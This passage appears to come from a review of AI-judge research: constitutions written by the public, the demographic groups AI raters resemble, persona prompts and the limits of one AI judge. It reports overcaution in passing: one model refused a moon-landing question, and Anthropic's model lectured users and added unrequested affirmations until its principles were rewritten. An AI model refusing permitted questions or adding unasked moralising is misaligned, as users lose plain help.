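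The political lean did not measurably change. The difference between how closely American liberals and conservatives matched the answers was about the same for both models. The model with the public's constitution matched every political group 2 to 3 points less closely, probably because it declined more of the survey questions. A constitution from a roughly representative sample therefore didn't make the model's opinions more representative. Both models had the same pretraining and helpfulness ratings, which could have preserved the existing lean.

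The rules did affect which questions the models refused. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so they don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference. But they suggest that changing who writes a constitution can change whether a model refuses, even when the raters stay the same.

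In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries about how models should behave and compared their views with its written rules, the Model Spec. The respondents largely agreed with the rules. OpenAI revised some of the parts they disagreed with and left others unchanged, so the company kept the final say. Unlike Huang and colleagues' experiment, the survey didn't test how the revisions would change a trained model.

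### Which people does an AI judge resemble?

An AI judge's own standards matter wherever the rules don't settle a case. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by GPT-4o and Claude with those of American annotators on the same five-point scale, covering the offensiveness of 1,500 online comments and the politeness of 3,717 emails.

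Both models' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White ones, by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. On offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age. At that rate, a 65-year-old's ratings would be about 0.4 points further from the models' than a 25-year-old's, though this estimate is rough because the published figure is rounded. Gender made no significant difference. On politeness, the models' ratings were furthest from those of people who hadn't finished high school, but that result is based on only 76 ratings. Together, the demographic characteristics explained little of the variation in these distances.

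In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each group of annotators, they compared the percentage who chose each of the five possible ratings with the probability the model gave that rating, using the same kind of distance as Santurkar and colleagues. In the combined results, every model was closest to college-educated annotators, and nearly all were closer to White annotators than to Black ones. For instruction-tuned models, the racial gap averaged 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step.

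The gap was nearly twice as large (0.089) among purely pretrained models, so the raters who helped tune the tuned models can't have created all of it, and tuning may even have reduced it. Part of the measured gap comes from having fewer Black annotators per text, since it shrank when the researchers compared equal numbers. The two studies are also not fully independent, because their offensiveness and politeness ratings came from the same dataset. If its Black annotators were unusual, that would affect both results.

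Evidence from outside the United States is weaker. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, studied four small models from the Llama and Qwen families. When a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, they measured how unusual the choice was. They then compared the pattern of these scores with the patterns of individual annotators in Davani and colleagues' international study of offensiveness, and counted how many members of each group were in the quarter most similar to the model.

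A group of average closeness to the models would have about 25% of its members in that quarter. When Lai and colleagues derived the models' patterns from three other datasets, the share was about 22% for Sub-Saharan African men aged 18 to 30 and 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The African group had 169 men, so about 36 fell in that quarter instead of the expected 42. A shortfall of six people could easily be due to chance, especially since this was the lowest of ten groups.

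Lai and colleagues used the same annotators in every calculation, so repeating it for all four models and all three datasets added no new people. They consider the result robust because it was almost identical each time. But when they derived the models' patterns from Davani and colleagues' data instead, the groups closest to and most distant from the models varied from model to model.

None of these studies compares an AI judge with the human pool it would replace. A mostly White pool's ratings might differ from Black annotators' ratings as much as GPT-4o's do, or more. Researchers would have to measure both differences on the same texts to find out whether AI feedback makes the mismatch worse.

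### Telling the judge whom to imitate

If an AI judge's ratings resemble those of some groups more than others, a developer could try to correct this by telling it to answer as a member of a particular group. A panel of such personas could match census demographics without the developer hiring any raters.

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on seven datasets and found that adding demographic profiles to prompts raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. But for five of the datasets the researchers didn't know who the annotators were, so they borrowed profiles from another study. On one of these, a collection of comments labelled for toxicity, the accuracy of Meta's OPT-IML model rose from 58% to 64%. The profiles didn't describe these annotators, so they can't have helped the model represent them. Because the researchers took a majority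 vote over several profiles, the gain may have come from combining answers to slightly different prompts.

Beck and colleagues found that giving InstructGPT an annotator's real profile only slightly improved its predictions of that person's labels, raising accuracy from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered up to 35% of a model's predictions, so a change in labels after adding a profile doesn't show that the model has adopted a group's perspective. Schäfer and colleagues found that irrelevant details, such as a star sign or house number, sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic details did, though not in a consistent direction.

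Occhipinti and colleagues measured whether giving the judge a persona moved its ratings towards those of the group the persona described. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall human average, and how far the persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating and group | Group's real difference | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
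| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models' ratings overstated one real difference between groups, showed another that doesn't exist and reversed the direction of a third. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its match with Black annotators by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman reduced the match by 0.087. Both reductions are larger than the average gap between Black and White annotators that a persona would have to correct. Larger models matched people better overall but didn't benefit more from personas.

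Personas did help 10 of the 11 purely pretrained models, and instruction-tuned models also matched several groups better on politeness. But the models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did, so a persona that raised all the ratings would improve the match. Only 5 of the 11 politeness personas shifted the ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. A developer who tested only whether accuracy improved could mistake a general rise in ratings for successful imitation of the group.

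### What the rules leave to the judge

The case for written rules is strongest where a developer knows what it wants. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and work out their combined effect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a constitution lets the public see and debate a model's values. Rules are also easier to correct than labels. When Anthropic's model began to lecture users or add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and its answers seemed to improve. Correcting human labels that rewarded evasion would have required new ratings.

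But people can read a rule without knowing how a judge will apply it. They may all agree that an answer should be wise and ethical yet disagree about what such an answer would say about the death penalty. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles produced fairly harmless models, while specific principles gave finer control. It also notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues likewise had no direct measure of this, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

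How a developer combines the rules also affects the labels. Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for each comparison, so an idea that appears in several principles influences more labels, just as a group with more raters does. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues merged similar proposals from the public so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight. Readers of a constitution could easily overlook this weighting.

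A single judge also has a weakness that a varied rater pool doesn't, because all its labels reflect one set of preferences. A statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that the judge does. Suppose 60% of the public prefers answer A to a contested question, but the judge gives it a probability of only 45%. At a β of 0.1, a model that starts undecided would in theory give A 98% of the time after training on the public's choices and 12% after training on the judge's. Collecting a million AI labels would make the 45% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%.

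Using several AI judges would help if their biases differed enough to cancel out. But all 23 models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study were closest to college-educated annotators, so averaging their ratings would probably leave that bias in place. Judges from different companies may share pretraining text and may have learned from one another's answers or from similar raters. If a developer also uses the same judge to evaluate the finished model, the evaluation is unlikely to reveal a bias that the judge introduced in training.

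The survey describes research on a compromise in which developers combine many cheap AI labels with a small set of careful human ones. The human labels show where the AI judge differs from people, so the developer can adjust for the difference. This makes a representative pool more affordable, because far fewer human ratings are needed. It also gives each person in the pool more influence. If the pool consists of young graduates, the developer will correct the judge towards their views, and the correction will affect every AI label.
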